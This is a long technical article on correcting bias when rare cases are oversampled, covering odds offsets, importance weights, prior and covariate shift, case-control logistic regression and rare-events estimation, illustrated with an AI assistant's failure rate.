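# Correcting bias when rare cases are oversampled in training and evaluation data

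## What an enriched dataset is and how it misleads

An enriched dataset contains a larger share of some rare kind of case than the population of interest does. Medical researchers build such datasets to study rare diseases, banks to study fraud, and developers of AI systems to study their systems' failures. A file with as many sick people as healthy ones is useful for learning how the two groups differ, but it is a poor guide to how common the disease is. Many of the quantities one might compute from the file depend on how common the disease is, so they need to be corrected. The corrections rest on simple arithmetic, which one example can show.

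Suppose an AI assistant holds 1,000,000 conversations, and its developer counts 1,000 of them as failures, for example because they contain dangerous medical advice. The prevalence of failures is their share of the population of interest. Here that population is the assistant's ordinary use in deployment, and the prevalence is 0.1%. The developer builds a dataset from all 1,000 failures and 1,000 conversations drawn at random from the other 999,000. A case's sampling fraction is its probability of entering the dataset, which is 1 for a failure and 1 in 999 for any other conversation. Failures make up half of this dataset, 500 times their share in deployment.

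A prevalence of 0.1% is realistic. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, rated 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, and found severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Only some of the replies to those messages would be failures.

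### Why developers enrich

A random sample of 2,000 conversations would contain two failures on average, and about one such sample in seven would contain none. Two examples are too few to train a detector or to tell whether a new version of the assistant fails less often than the old one. The developer would have to label about a million randomly sampled conversations to collect 1,000 failures, and good labels are expensive. OpenAI drew on more than 170 clinicians for its work on mental health, and the psychiatrists and psychologists among them reviewed a little over 1,800 responses.

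The image-sharing platform Pinterest looks for forbidden content by sampling more heavily where a risk score is high. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) gives the same two reasons for this, the rarity of violations and the price of human review. Pinterest has since handed the labeling to a language model, which cut the cost more than tenfold, but it still enriches its samples because, when violations are rare enough, even cheap labels would go almost entirely to content that breaks no rules without enrichment.

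Sometimes the labels already exist, and the expensive part is running the model being tested. *AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues, 2026) reduces a synthetic set of bank transactions, some of which belong to money-laundering schemes, so that language models can be tested on it. One test portion holds 1,015,669 transactions, and each needs its own long prompt. The reduced version keeps all 1,251 illicit transactions and 2,502 of the legitimate ones, favoring those that look suspicious. Apart from that preference, it matches the running example.

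### What goes wrong

A model trained on the enriched dataset predicts probabilities of failure that are too high. The simplest example is a model that ignores the conversation and always predicts the same probability. The best such prediction is 0.5 on the dataset but 0.001 in deployment. A model that does read the conversation adjusts its predictions up or down from the same wrong baseline. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a survey of one family of balancing methods, describes this as a classifier learning a class prior that differs from the population's. The effect is much the same whether the dataset is balanced by discarding common cases, copying rare ones, or creating new rare ones by interpolating between real ones, as SMOTE does.

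The dataset's failure rate can't be used to estimate how often the assistant fails in deployment. Half of the 2,000 conversations are failures because the developer chose that proportion. If the developer had kept 9,000 non-failures instead of 1,000, the rate would have been 10% for the same assistant. A test made of difficult prompts has the same problem, but less obviously. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes benchmarks built around cases that earlier models handled badly, and warns that their error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". Such benchmarks can still show that one model handles hard cases better than another.

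Precision, the share of flagged cases that are true failures, is much higher on an enriched dataset than in deployment. A detector that flags every conversation has a precision of 50% on the dataset and 0.1% in deployment, although it cannot tell failures from non-failures. On the reduced set of Nitarach and colleagues, the corresponding figures are 33.3% and 0.123%. A useful detector has higher precision in both places, but its precision on the dataset is still inflated because its false alarms come from the class that the developer cut by a factor of 999. Enrichment by random sampling does not bias sensitivity, the share of true failures that the detector flags, or the false positive rate, the share of non-failures that it flags. Each is calculated within a single class, so it does not depend on the proportions of the classes.

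### From dataset odds to deployment odds

If the developer knows both prevalences, correcting a predicted probability takes one multiplication. It is easiest in odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen, so that a probability of 0.90 is odds of 9. Write F for failure, N for non-failure, and x for whatever the model sees of the conversation. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each class once x is known:

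P(F | x) = P(x | F) × P(F) / P(x)

P(N | x) = P(x | N) × P(N) / P(x)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(x):

P(F | x) / P(N | x) = [P(x | F) / P(x | N)] × [P(F) / P(N)]

The left side is the odds of failure given the conversation. On the right, the first bracket measures how much more typical this conversation is of failures than of non-failures, and the second is the prior odds of failure, before anyone has looked at the conversation.

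The equation holds in deployment and in the dataset alike. The prior odds differ between the two. The first bracket does not, because the dataset holds every failure and a random draw of the rest, so that within each class every sort of conversation turns up as often as it does in deployment, give or take chance. Writing the equation once for each and dividing leaves

deployment odds = dataset odds × (deployment prior odds / dataset prior odds)

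In the example, the prior odds of failure are 1 to 999 in deployment and 1 to 1 in the dataset, so the correction divides all odds by 999. A conversation that scores 0.90 on the enriched set has odds of 9 there and 9/999, or about 0.00901, in deployment. Its probability of failure in deployment is therefore 0.00901/1.00901, or about 0.9%. This is about nine times the prevalence, so the score is still informative, but the conversation is more than 99% likely to be fine.

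| Probability on the enriched set | Odds on the enriched set | Odds in deployment | Probability in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.111 | 0.000111 | 0.011% |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.00100 | 0.10% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.00901 | 0.89% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.0991 | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 999 | 1 | 50% |

On a logarithmic scale, the multiplication becomes adding a constant called an offset, here about −6.9. In logistic regression, this changes only the intercept. The conversations stay in the same order, but decisions that depend on the size of the number change. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) point out in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* that a doctor who treats everyone with a predicted risk of 0.1 or more accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. If a developer applied that threshold to uncorrected scores from the enriched set,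 they would review about 9,000 ordinary conversations for each failure among conversations scoring near 0.1.

With more than two classes, the rule multiplies the probability of each class by its new share divided by its old share, then rescales the results to add up to 1 (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, 2021). For the same conversation, this gives 0.90 × 0.002 = 0.0018 for failure and 0.10 × 1.998 = 0.1998 for non-failure, so the rescaled probability of failure is again 0.89%.

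All this assumes that 0.90 was right for the dataset, which depends on the model's calibration. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), a study of clinical risk models, defines calibration as "the agreement between predicted and actual risk". Of the conversations that score 0.90, for example, 90% should be failures. Calibration is specific to a population, so a model that is perfectly calibrated on the enriched set can overstate the risk a hundredfold in deployment. A calibrated model can also be useless for identifying failures. If 0.1% of conversations in deployment are failures, a model that gives every conversation a probability of 0.001 is calibrated but can't tell which ones are failures.

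The odds correction does not fix a model that was already badly calibrated on the enriched dataset. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that when the prevalence changes, an error in the log-odds stays the same size, while the error in the probability may grow or shrink. Suppose the model gives a probability of 99% where the true figure on the enriched set is 90%, an error that looks tolerable. After correction, the model gives 9.0% where the true figure is 0.89%, a tenfold overstatement.

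### Importance weights

The alternative is to leave the predictions unchanged and weight the cases so that the dataset matches the target proportions. A case's importance weight is its probability in the target population divided by its probability in the dataset. This is 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, for a failure and 0.999/0.5, or 1.998, for any other conversation. These are the same multipliers as in the many-class rule above. In an average that divides by the total weight, only the ratio between the weights matters, so we can multiply both by 500 and use the simpler values 1 and 999. Each weight is then the inverse of the fraction of that kind of conversation that the developer sampled, so each ordinary conversation in the dataset represents itself and 998 that the developer left out.

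Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, give the short proof that such weights work. Let p(z) be the probability of a case z in the population, q(z) its probability in the dataset, and g(z) any quantity of interest. The expected value of the weighted quantity in the dataset is

Σ q(z) × [p(z) / q(z)] × g(z) = Σ p(z) × g(z)

since q cancels, and the right-hand side is the population average. The weighted estimate is therefore unbiased: over many repeated draws of the dataset it averages out to the true value.

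Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 failures are long, meaning more than twenty turns, and so are 200 of the 1,000 sampled others. A plain count puts the share of long conversations at 40%. The weighted count is 600 × 1 + 200 × 999 = 200,400 out of a total weight of 1,000,000, or about 20%. The weighted share of failures is 1,000 out of 1,000,000, as it must be. The weighted estimate is unbiased but not exact. One more long conversation among the sampled others would move it by a tenth of a percentage point, and it will often miss by a point or so by chance. Nitarach and colleagues add that a ratio of weighted counts, such as precision, can be slightly biased in a finite sample even when the counts are unbiased.

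The cancellation also requires that q(z) be above zero wherever p(z) is. If the developer had left out all conversations in Finnish, no weight could correct for their absence. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, states formally that they would need an infinite weight.

### Prior shift and covariate shift

The odds correction and the weights of 1 and 999 both assume that enrichment changed only the proportions of the classes. In this kind of change, called prior shift or label shift, P(F) changes but the distributions of inputs within each class, P(x | F) and P(x | N), stay the same. *Shift Happens* (2021) gives sampling by class as an example. *Dive into Deep Learning* recommends assuming label shift when the label causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms. For example, influenza becomes more common in winter, but its symptoms stay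 much the same.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of failure given the input, P(F | x), does not. Suppose the developer had oversampled conversations about medicine, whether or not they failed. Medical conversations would be too common in the dataset, but each would be as likely to be a failure as before. A probability that was right for the dataset would also be right in deployment, and dividing its odds by 999 would make it wrong. Population averages would still need weights that depend on the topic. The two assumptions can both hold if the input fully determines the label, because the odds are then zero or infinite and multiplying them by a constant doesn't change them.

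Real collections may satisfy neither assumption. Dive into Deep Learning describes a startup developing a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it used blood from university students instead. A classifier could separate the two groups by age or hormone levels alone. The textbook calls this an extreme covariate shift that conventional methods probably can't correct. It also violates the prior shift assumption, because the students were not a random sample of the healthy men who would take the test. A developer who takes failures from user complaints and ordinary conversations from another source runs the same risk. The running example avoids this risk by assuming that the developer knows every failure and draws the other conversations at random.

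### Weights in training

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) observes that a developer can use the ratio of new to old prevalence to update a finished model's predictions or to weight the cases when retraining the model.

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Here it takes in a conversation and returns a probability of failure. A loss function measures how bad that prediction is, given the true label. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer. For a real failure, a prediction of 0.90 has a loss of 0.11, and a prediction of 0.10 has a loss of 2.30. Training changes the parameters in small steps, one batch of examples at a time, to lower the average loss over the training set.

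That average is meant to estimate the average over the population, but on an enriched dataset it estimates the average over the wrong population. Multiplying the loss of each ordinary conversation by 999 corrects this in expectation, by the same cancellation as before. For the crude model that always gives one number, the best number moves from 0.5 to 1,000/(1,000 + 999,000) = 0.001.

Training to convergence means continuing until further steps hardly change the loss. A small model still makes errors at that point because it cannot fit every example at once, and the importance weights determine which errors remain. An overparameterized network has enough capacity to fit every training label, including wrong ones, and with long enough training it can reach interpolation, where it fits them all perfectly. There are then no training errors left to balance against one another, and importance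 weights can lose most of their effect.

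## Case-control studies and regression for rare events, from 1951

Epidemiologists were correcting enriched samples decades before anyone trained a large neural network. Their standard design for a rare disease is the case-control study. Researchers gather people who have the disease (cases) and people who do not (controls), then compare how many in each group had an exposure such as smoking or working with asbestos. The alternative is to follow a large healthy population until enough people fall ill, which can take years. The developer's 1,000 failures and 1,000 ordinary conversations also form a case-control sample, with the ordinary conversations as controls.

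Such a sample cannot show how common the disease is among smokers, because the researchers chose the number of controls. In 1951 the statistician Jerome Cornfield showed that the odds ratio survives this choice. The odds ratio is the odds of disease among exposed people divided by the odds among unexposed people. In the running example, 600 of the failures and 200 of the controls were long conversations. If the controls mirror the 999,000 ordinary conversations exactly, the counts are:

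| | Failures | Controls in the dataset | Ordinary conversations in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 600 | 200 | 199,800 |
| Short | 400 | 800 | 799,200 |

In the dataset, the odds of failure are 600/200 = 3 for long conversations and 400/800 = 0.5 for short ones, a ratio of 6. In deployment both odds are 999 times smaller, so their ratio is still 6. The ratio of the risks, however, changes. Failures make up 75% of the long conversations in the dataset and 33% of the short ones, a ratio of 2.25, but in deployment the shares are 0.299% and 0.050%, a ratio of 5.99. Odds and probabilities are nearly equal when an event is rare, so the dataset's odds ratio is a good estimate of how much riskier long conversations are in deployment.

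The 999 cancels only under prior shift, which means that long and short controls must have had the same chance of entering the dataset. In *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, the political scientists King and Zeng (2001) warn against comparing liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of Americans, because the patients also differ from the sample in how readily they seek medical care.

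### Why only the intercept changes

Logistic regression extends the odds ratio to many features at once. It assumes that

ln[P(F | x) / P(N | x)] = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

where α is the intercept and each β is a slope. Raising a feature by one unit multiplies the odds of failure by e^β, so e^β is that feature's odds ratio.

Let a(F) and a(N) be the sampling fractions of failures and non-failures. Among conversations with features x, the failures that reach the dataset are in proportion to P(F | x) × a(F) and the non-failures to P(N | x) × a(N). The log-odds in the dataset are therefore

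ln[P(F | x) a(F) / (P(N | x) a(N))] = α + ln[a(F) / a(N)] + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

The new term does not contain x, so it shifts the intercept and does not change the slopes. Fithian and Hastie (2014) derive the shift this way in *Local case-control sampling*. Their derivation also covers sampling fractions that vary with x, in which case the shift also varies with x.

For the running example the shift is ln 999 = 6.91, the same offset as before. A regression on the dataset with length as its only feature has an intercept of ln(400/800) = −0.69 and a slope of ln 6 = 1.79. Subtracting 6.91 gives an intercept of −7.60, or odds of 0.0005005 for a short conversation, and 400/799,200 is the same number. King and Zeng call this method prior correction. They write the offset in terms of the prevalence τ and the share of events in the sample, ȳ:

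offset = ln[((1 − τ)/τ) × (ȳ/(1 − ȳ))]

With τ = 0.001 and ȳ = 0.5, the offset is again ln 999. If the developer had kept 9,000 controls, ȳ would be 0.1 and the offset would be ln 111 = 4.71. King and Zeng point out that the formula also applies to a neural network with a logistic output, where only the constant in the last layer needs correcting.

The derivation has a gap because logistic regression treats the labels as random and the features as given, while in a case-control study the researchers fix the number of people with each label and the features vary. The likelihood for that design involves the unknown distribution of features in the population. Anderson in 1972 and Prentice and Pyke in 1979 justified ignoring this and running an ordinary logistic regression. *A Unified Three-Stage Weighting Framework for Causal Inference and Mediation Analysis* (2026) credits them, along with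 Cornfield, for the method's dominance in epidemiology. Economists, who call the design choice-based sampling, trace the correction to Manski and Lerman (1977), who credited an unpublished comment by Daniel McFadden. King and Zeng show that two more elaborate estimators from econometrics reduce to the same offset when the model is logistic.

Estimating the slopes doesn't require knowing the prevalence, but calculating the offset does. If the developer knew only that between 0.05% and 0.2% of conversations fail, the offset for a balanced dataset would lie between 6.21 and 7.60, and a score of 0.90 would correspond to a risk between 0.45% and 1.8%.

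### Offset or weights

Manski and Lerman instead proposed multiplying each record's contribution to the log-likelihood by its importance weight, here 1 for a failure and 999 for a control, so the intercept needs no offset. *Variance estimation for generalized linear regression with binary outcome* (2026) describes weighting as standard for studies that record a few facts about a large group of people and take expensive measurements on only some of them.

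With length as the only feature, the two methods agree exactly. The weighted odds of failure for short conversations are 400/(800 × 999) = 0.0005005. The model has two parameters and two groups to fit, so it can match both failure rates, leaving no error for the weights to shift from one group to the other.

The methods diverge when the model is too simple for the data. Fithian and Hastie illustrate this with an invented disease. Half the population eats oatmeal, and 10% has a family history of the disease. The true log-odds of disease, with the corresponding probabilities in brackets, are:

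| | No family history | Family history |
|---|---|---|
| No oatmeal | −5 (0.7%) | −4 (1.8%) |
| Oatmeal | −10 (0.005%) | −1 (27%) |

Oatmeal protects most people and harms those with a family history. A logistic regression with one slope for oatmeal and one for family history can't represent this, because it assumes the same odds ratio for oatmeal in both groups. The estimated odds ratio is about 4.0 when the model is fitted to the whole population, which makes oatmeal look harmful, but 0.44 when it is fitted to equal numbers of cases and controls, which makes oatmeal look protective. The offset can't correct this difference because it changes only the intercept.

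The reversal happens because logistic regression fits probabilities, not log-odds. In the population, people without a family history have a risk below 1% whatever they eat, so a large error in their log-odds barely changes the number of predicted cases. In the balanced sample, the risk for those who avoid oatmeal rises to about a quarter, so the same error in log-odds produces a large error in probability. Fithian and Hastie cite Xie and Manski, who showed in 1989 that when the model is wrong, the estimated slopes depend on the ratio of cases to controls. Using two controls per case instead of one therefore changes the estimates, and collecting more data does not remove the difference.

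Inverse sampling weights bring the oatmeal estimate back to 4.0 as the sample grows. This is the model's best approximation to the population, but it is wrong for both groups in it. The true odds ratio is e^−5, or 0.007, for people without a family history and e^3, or 20, for people with one. Adding a term that gives each group its own odds ratio would fix the problem under either method. Comparing the weighted and unweighted slopes is therefore a simple check on the model. If they differ by more than chance would explain, the model is probably misspecified.

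When the model is correct, weighting makes its estimates less precise. A few heavily weighted records can dominate the fit, such as the rare controls that closely resemble failures, each of which counts 999 times. A common approximation to the effective sample size divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights. For the 2,000 conversations this gives about 1,002, roughly half the actual number. Scott and Wild measured this loss of precision for regression in 1986, and King and Zeng, who cite them, judge it to be small.

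King and Zeng recommend the offset to researchers who are confident of their model and weighting to everyone else who knows the prevalence. Sample size should also affect the choice. The error from a wrong model stays the same as data accumulate, while the extra variance from weighting shrinks, so the case for weights is strongest in large samples. *Sequential Testing for Assessing the Incremental Value of Biomarkers* (2025) acknowledges that logistic models are often wrong in practice, but uses an unweighted regression for its pancreatic cancer study because only a case-control sample was available. Researchers who do use weights also need different standard errors. In King and Zeng's simulations, the usual ones were very inaccurate for weighted fits once most of the non-events had been dropped, and a robust formula corrected them.

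*Generalised raking and stabilised weights for regression modelling in two-phase samples* (Chen, Slone and colleagues, 2026) studies two ways to reduce the precision lost by weighting. Stabilized weights multiply each weight by a function of the features, chosen to make the weights less variable. In case-control logistic regression this can recover all the lost precision, but it assumes that the model is right, and the main reason for weighting is to avoid that assumption. Generalized raking does not need the assumption. It changes the weights as little as possible while making the weighted totals match known population totals. For example, the developer's weights imply 200,400 long conversations. If the server logs record 210,000, raking adjusts the weights to give that total. The gain in precision depends on how closely the known quantities track each record's influence on the slopes.

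### The number of events and their share

King and Zeng came to the subject through the study of war. Their example lists pairs of countries in each year since the Second World War. Of its 303,814 observations, 1,042, or 0.34%, were at war. Most of the others are pairs such as Burkina Faso and St. Lucia, which have little to do with each other. Researchers had collected huge numbers of such pairs because they feared having too few wars, so they could afford only crude measurements of each. A sample of all the wars and an equal number of peaceful pairs would hold 2,084 observations and need an offset of ln(302,772/1,042) = 5.67. In a companion paper, *Explaining Rare Events in International Relations* (2001), King and Zeng wrote that such sampling could save 99% of the variable costs of data collection, which researchers could spend on better measurements.

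Their other concern was that logistic regression underestimates the probability of rare events in small samples, including random ones. Suppose that events tend to have high values of some feature. Thousands of non-events show clearly how high the feature can go without an event, but a handful of events is unlikely to include one from the low end of their range. The regression therefore places the boundary between the groups too high and predicts too few events. For a simple model with one feature whose slope is already known, King and Zeng give a rough formula for the bias in the intercept, where n is the number of observations and p the share of events:

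bias ≈ (p − 0.5) / [n × p × (1 − p)]

King and Zeng correct for this in two steps. They first estimate the bias of each coefficient and subtract it, which also reduces the variance. They then allow for the remaining uncertainty in the coefficients by averaging the predicted probability over their plausible values instead of using only the best estimate. If V is the variance of the predicted log-odds and π the predicted probability, the averaging adds about (0.5 − π) × π × (1 − π) × V. With π = 1% and V = 0.25, the prediction rises to 1.12%. Subtracting this term would give a nearly unbiased estimate, but King and Zeng prefer to add it because that gives a smaller average squared error.

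They tested the corrections on 1,000 simulated datasets for each setting and compared the risk at a high value of the feature with the risk at a low value. The table shows how much this relative risk changed when they replaced ordinary logistic regression with their method. The expected events column is the product of the first two columns.

| Share of events | Observations | Expected events | Change in relative risk, percentage points |
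|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 500 | 5.5 | 332 |
| 1.1% | 1,000 | 11 | 173 |
| 2.8% | 500 | 14 | 128 |
| 1.1% | 2,000 | 22 | 78 |
| 2.8% | 1,000 | 28 | 63 |
| 0.15% | 20,000 | 30 | 53.5 |
| 2.8% | 2,000 | 56 | 28 |

The true relative risk in these simulations was about 7, or 700%, so a change of 28 points is minor, but a change of 332 points is not. King and Zeng stress that even 20,000 observations are too few if the events are rare enough. But the change falls steadily as the number of events rises, regardless of their share of the observations. Thirty events in 20,000 observations give nearly the same result as 28 in 1,000.

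In *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, a widely read reply, the sociologist Paul Allison (2012) accepts King and Zeng's analysis but objects to the lesson many readers took from it, that a low event rate is itself a problem. Twenty events are a problem whether the sample has 1,000 observations or 100,000, while 2,000 events in 100,000 are plenty. King and Zeng's formula supports this. When p is small, the bias is close to −1/(2np), where np is the number of events, so it is about −0.025 for 20 events in either sample and −0.00025 for 2,000.

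Allison recommends a method by David Firth that adds a penalty to the likelihood. King and Zeng had found that it gives almost the same answers as their own method. It also works when a feature perfectly separates the events from the non-events, a case where ordinary logistic regression has no finite solution. Allison told a reader with two events among 214 people that no method would help. The same would be true of the developer's random sample of 2,000 conversations, which would contain two failures on average. Allison quotes a rule of thumb of ten events per coefficient, so the 1,000 failures in the enriched dataset are enough for about 100 coefficients.

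### Discarding controls and copying failures

Standard theory for logistic regression holds the share of events fixed as the dataset grows. Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, lets the share fall towards zero while the number of events rises, and proves that the variance of the estimates then shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of events, not the number of observations. In one simulation, the dataset grew from 1,000 observations to a million, while the expected number of events grew only from 20 to 160. The mean squared error of the slope fell by a factor of about nine, close to the eightfold growth in events.

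Most of the controls are therefore expendable, as the table of long and short conversations illustrates. The usual formula for the variance of a log odds ratio adds the reciprocals of the four counts. For the 2,000 conversations, the variance is 1/600 + 1/400 + 1/200 + 1/800 = 0.0104. With all 999,000 ordinary conversations, it would be 0.0042, nearly all of it due to the failures.

| Controls kept | Controls per failure | 95% interval for the odds ratio of 6 | Variance compared with keeping all |
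|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.9 to 7.3 | 2.50 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 5.1 to 7.1 | 1.75 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 5.2 to 6.9 | 1.30 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 5.2 to 6.9 | 1.15 |
| 999,000 | 999 | 5.3 to 6.8 | 1.00 |

Keeping ten controls per failure, 1% of those available, loses little precision. King and Zeng advise that collecting more than two to five controls per event is seldom worth the expense, and Wang proves that the loss vanishes in the limit if the remaining controls still far outnumber the events. In a simulation with about 400 events in 100,000 observations, Wang found a clear loss when controls and events were roughly equal in number, but almost none when a tenth of the controls were kept. When few controls were kept, the offset gave more precise estimates than weighting, as theory predicts for a correct model. The two methods converged in precision as more controls were kept.

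Copying the rare events adds no information and can lose some. Wang analyzes a scheme that keeps every control and adds a random number of copies of each event, λ on average. After weighting to undo the copying, the variance of the estimate is 1 + λ/(1 + λ)² times what it would be with the original data. The increase peaks at 25% when λ is 1 and almost disappears when λ is very large. It occurs because some events happen to get more copies than others. Giving every event the same number of copies and weighting them back down would reproduce the original estimate exactly, but would take more computation. Wang's preference between the corrections is reversed here, because weighting is at least as precise as the offset after copying.

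Copying cases also makes the standard errors too small, because the software treats each copy as an independent observation. If the developer included each failure 999 times to match the 999,000 ordinary conversations, the formula above would give a standard error about a twentieth of the correct one.

### Choosing which controls to keep

Random sampling keeps many controls that are easy to tell apart from failures. Fithian and Hastie's method, local case-control sampling, favors conversations whose outcomes are surprising under a pilot, a rough model that gives each conversation a probability of failure p̃(x). The method keeps an ordinary conversation with probability p̃(x) and a failure with probability 1 − p̃(x). An ordinary conversation therefore has a one in five chance of being kept if the pilot gives it a 20% chance of failure, but only one in 2,000 if the pilot gives it a 0.05% chance.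 A logistic regression on the selected conversations then estimates how far off the pilot's coefficients were, and adding the pilot's coefficients to the new ones gives the final model. This addition is again an offset, but it now differs for each conversation.

In the running example, a pilot based on length would keep nearly all the failures and about 600 long and 400 short controls, instead of 200 and 800. The dataset would stay the same size, but the variance of the log odds ratio would fall from 2.5 to 2.0 times its value in the full data. Fithian and Hastie prove that this ratio is always two in large samples, however few records remain, if the model is right and the pilot is both accurate and independent of the data. Multiplying the selection probabilities by five, and weighting any record whose probability would then exceed one, lowers the ratio to 1.2 but keeps about three times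 as many records.

The method also works better than ordinary case-control sampling when the model is wrong. If the pilot estimate approaches the model's best approximation to the population as data accumulate, so does the final estimate. Weighted case-control sampling can supply such a pilot, and the pilot's imprecision does little harm. In one of Fithian and Hastie's simulations, the pilot was fifty times less efficient than the final estimate. But the method needs the features and label of every record before it selects any, so it saves computation but not labeling. An epidemiologist who hasn't yet paid for the blood tests, or a developer who hasn't yet labeled the conversations, can't use it in this form.

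Later methods chose the controls to minimize the variance of the coefficients. In *Scale-invariant Optimal Sampling for Rare-events Data with Sparse Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that these choices depend on the units of measurement. For example, recording the length of a conversation in words instead of thousands of words would change which controls such a method keeps. With some units, a model fitted to the supposedly optimal sample predicted about as poorly as one fitted to a random sample. The problem is worst when many features are irrelevant, because rescaling an irrelevant feature can give it a large influence on the selection. Wang and colleagues instead choose the controls to minimize prediction error, which does not depend on the units.

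## Selection by label, by features or by classifier flag, from 1952

The developer in the running example selected conversations only by label, so an offset or a pair of weights could undo the enrichment. Few real collections of failures are built this way. A developer may instead oversample a risky topic, or send reviewers only the conversations that a classifier flags, and the valid correction depends on which method the developer used.

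Survey statisticians had a general answer by 1952, when Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement from a Finite Universe*. Their technique covers samples whose members had unequal chances of selection. Let π_k be the sampling fraction of case k and y_k the quantity of interest, for example 1 for a failure and 0 for anything else. The estimate of the population total is a sum over the sampled cases:

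Σ y_k / π_k

The textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* calls the factor 1/π_k the design weight. Case k enters the sample with probability π_k and then contributes y_k/π_k, so on average it contributes y_k. This holds whether the developer favors failures, long conversations or cases from a particular weekday, as long as every case had a known, nonzero chance of selection. The weights of 1 and 999 are a special case of this weighting.

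These weights correct estimates of totals and rates. Whether a trained model also needs correcting depends on how the cases were selected. Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, defines a variable s that equals 1 if a case enters the dataset, and sorts datasets by what s depends on. Selection that depends only on the label produces prior shift, and selection that depends only on the features produces covariate shift. If selection depends on both, Zadrozny argues that the right relationship between features and label can't be learned unless another variable controls the selection and is available for every case, including those left out. A classifier's flag can be such a variable.

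| Selection depends on | What the dataset preserves | Correction for a model's predictions | Correction for estimated rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Mix of inputs within each class | Offset | Weights by class |
| Features | Probability of failure given the features | None if the model is well specified, otherwise weights by features | Weights by features |
| Classifier flag | Failure rate among flagged cases and among unflagged cases | Weights by flag, if the sample includes unflagged cases | Weights by flag, if the sample includes unflagged cases |

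### Selection by label

Here every failure must have the same chance of entering the dataset as every other failure, and the same must hold among the ordinary conversations. The running example meets this condition, so dividing its odds by 999 gives the right risks.

Suppose instead that the developer learns of failures from complaints, and users report every failure in a long conversation but only half of those in short ones. The dataset now holds 600 long failures and 200 short ones, with 200 long controls and 800 short ones as before. The odds ratio is 3/0.25 = 12, twice the true value, and no constant offset can fix it. Design weights of 1 for long failures and 2 for short ones would correct it, but the developer would need to know the reporting rates, which probably vary widely. Dobi and colleagues found that the prevalence of violations on Pinterest correlates only weakly with confirmed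 user reports.

### Selection by features

Now let the developer sample half of all long conversations and a twentieth of the short ones, without looking at the outcomes.

| | In deployment | Failures | Sampled | Failures sampled | Failure rate, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 200,400 | 600 | 100,200 | 300 | 0.299% |
| Short | 799,600 | 400 | 39,980 | 20 | 0.050% |

The failure rate in each row is the same in the sample as in deployment, but the overall rate in the sample is 0.228% (320 failures among 140,180 conversations), more than twice the prevalence in deployment.

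Using the offset to correct this gap, by multiplying all odds by (0.001/0.999)/(320/139,860), or about 0.44, would be a mistake. The predicted risk of a long conversation would fall from 0.299%, which was right, to 0.131%, and the model would predict about 440 failures per million conversations when there are 1,000. The same mistake can bias estimates of class proportions in unlabeled data. *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification under Structural Covariate Shift* (Damke and Hüllermeier, 2026) describes how methods built for prior shift give heavily biased answers when the training data come from a different part of a social network than the people of interest.

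The model needs weights only if it cannot represent the true rates. A logistic regression with length as its feature recovers the rates of 0.299% for long conversations and 0.050% for short ones, with or without weights. A model that gives every conversation the same probability can only predict an average, which depends on the mix of long and short conversations in the sample. It predicts 0.228% without weights, and 0.1% with weights of 2 for long conversations and 20 for short ones.

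Hidetoshi Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) gives the general result. For a misspecified model, the best weight in large samples is the density of the features in the population divided by their density in the dataset. For a correctly specified model, it is best to use no weights, because the weighted and unweighted fits approach the same answer and the weighted one is noisier. With a moderate sample, the best weights lie between these two, and Shimodaira proposed a criterion for choosing them. One family of compromises, which Kimura and Hino describe, raises the weights to a power λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, the tenfold difference between short and long conversations shrinks to a factor of about 3.2. Another replaces the denominator with a mixture of the two densities, which caps the largest weight at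 1/λ. Both approaches add some bias but make the estimates more stable.

Shimodaira compared only weighted fits with one another, and only in the limit of large samples. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2024) removed both restrictions in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation Is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*. They proved that for a well-specified model, no method beats the ordinary unweighted fit by more than a constant factor in the worst case. They also proved that weighting is optimal under certain kinds of worst-case misspecification if the weights are bounded. They suggest that large modern models are flexible enough to be approximately well specified. That may be true, but their main theorem assumes a loss with a single minimum and a sample that is large relative to the number of parameters, and most neural networks don't meet these assumptions.

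Zadrozny studied how selection bias affects different learning methods. In one experiment, she trained four kinds of classifier on census data, with people under 30 nine times as likely to be selected for the training set. As the training set grew, logistic regression came to perform as well as it did with unbiased data. Naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each class, got worse with more biased data. A support vector machine that tolerates some training errors never performed as well as it did with unbiased data. Decision trees did well, which surprised her because selection changes the rule they use to split the data. She lists logistic regression among the methods that selection by features does not harm, but by Shimodaira's result this holds only when the logistic form is correct.

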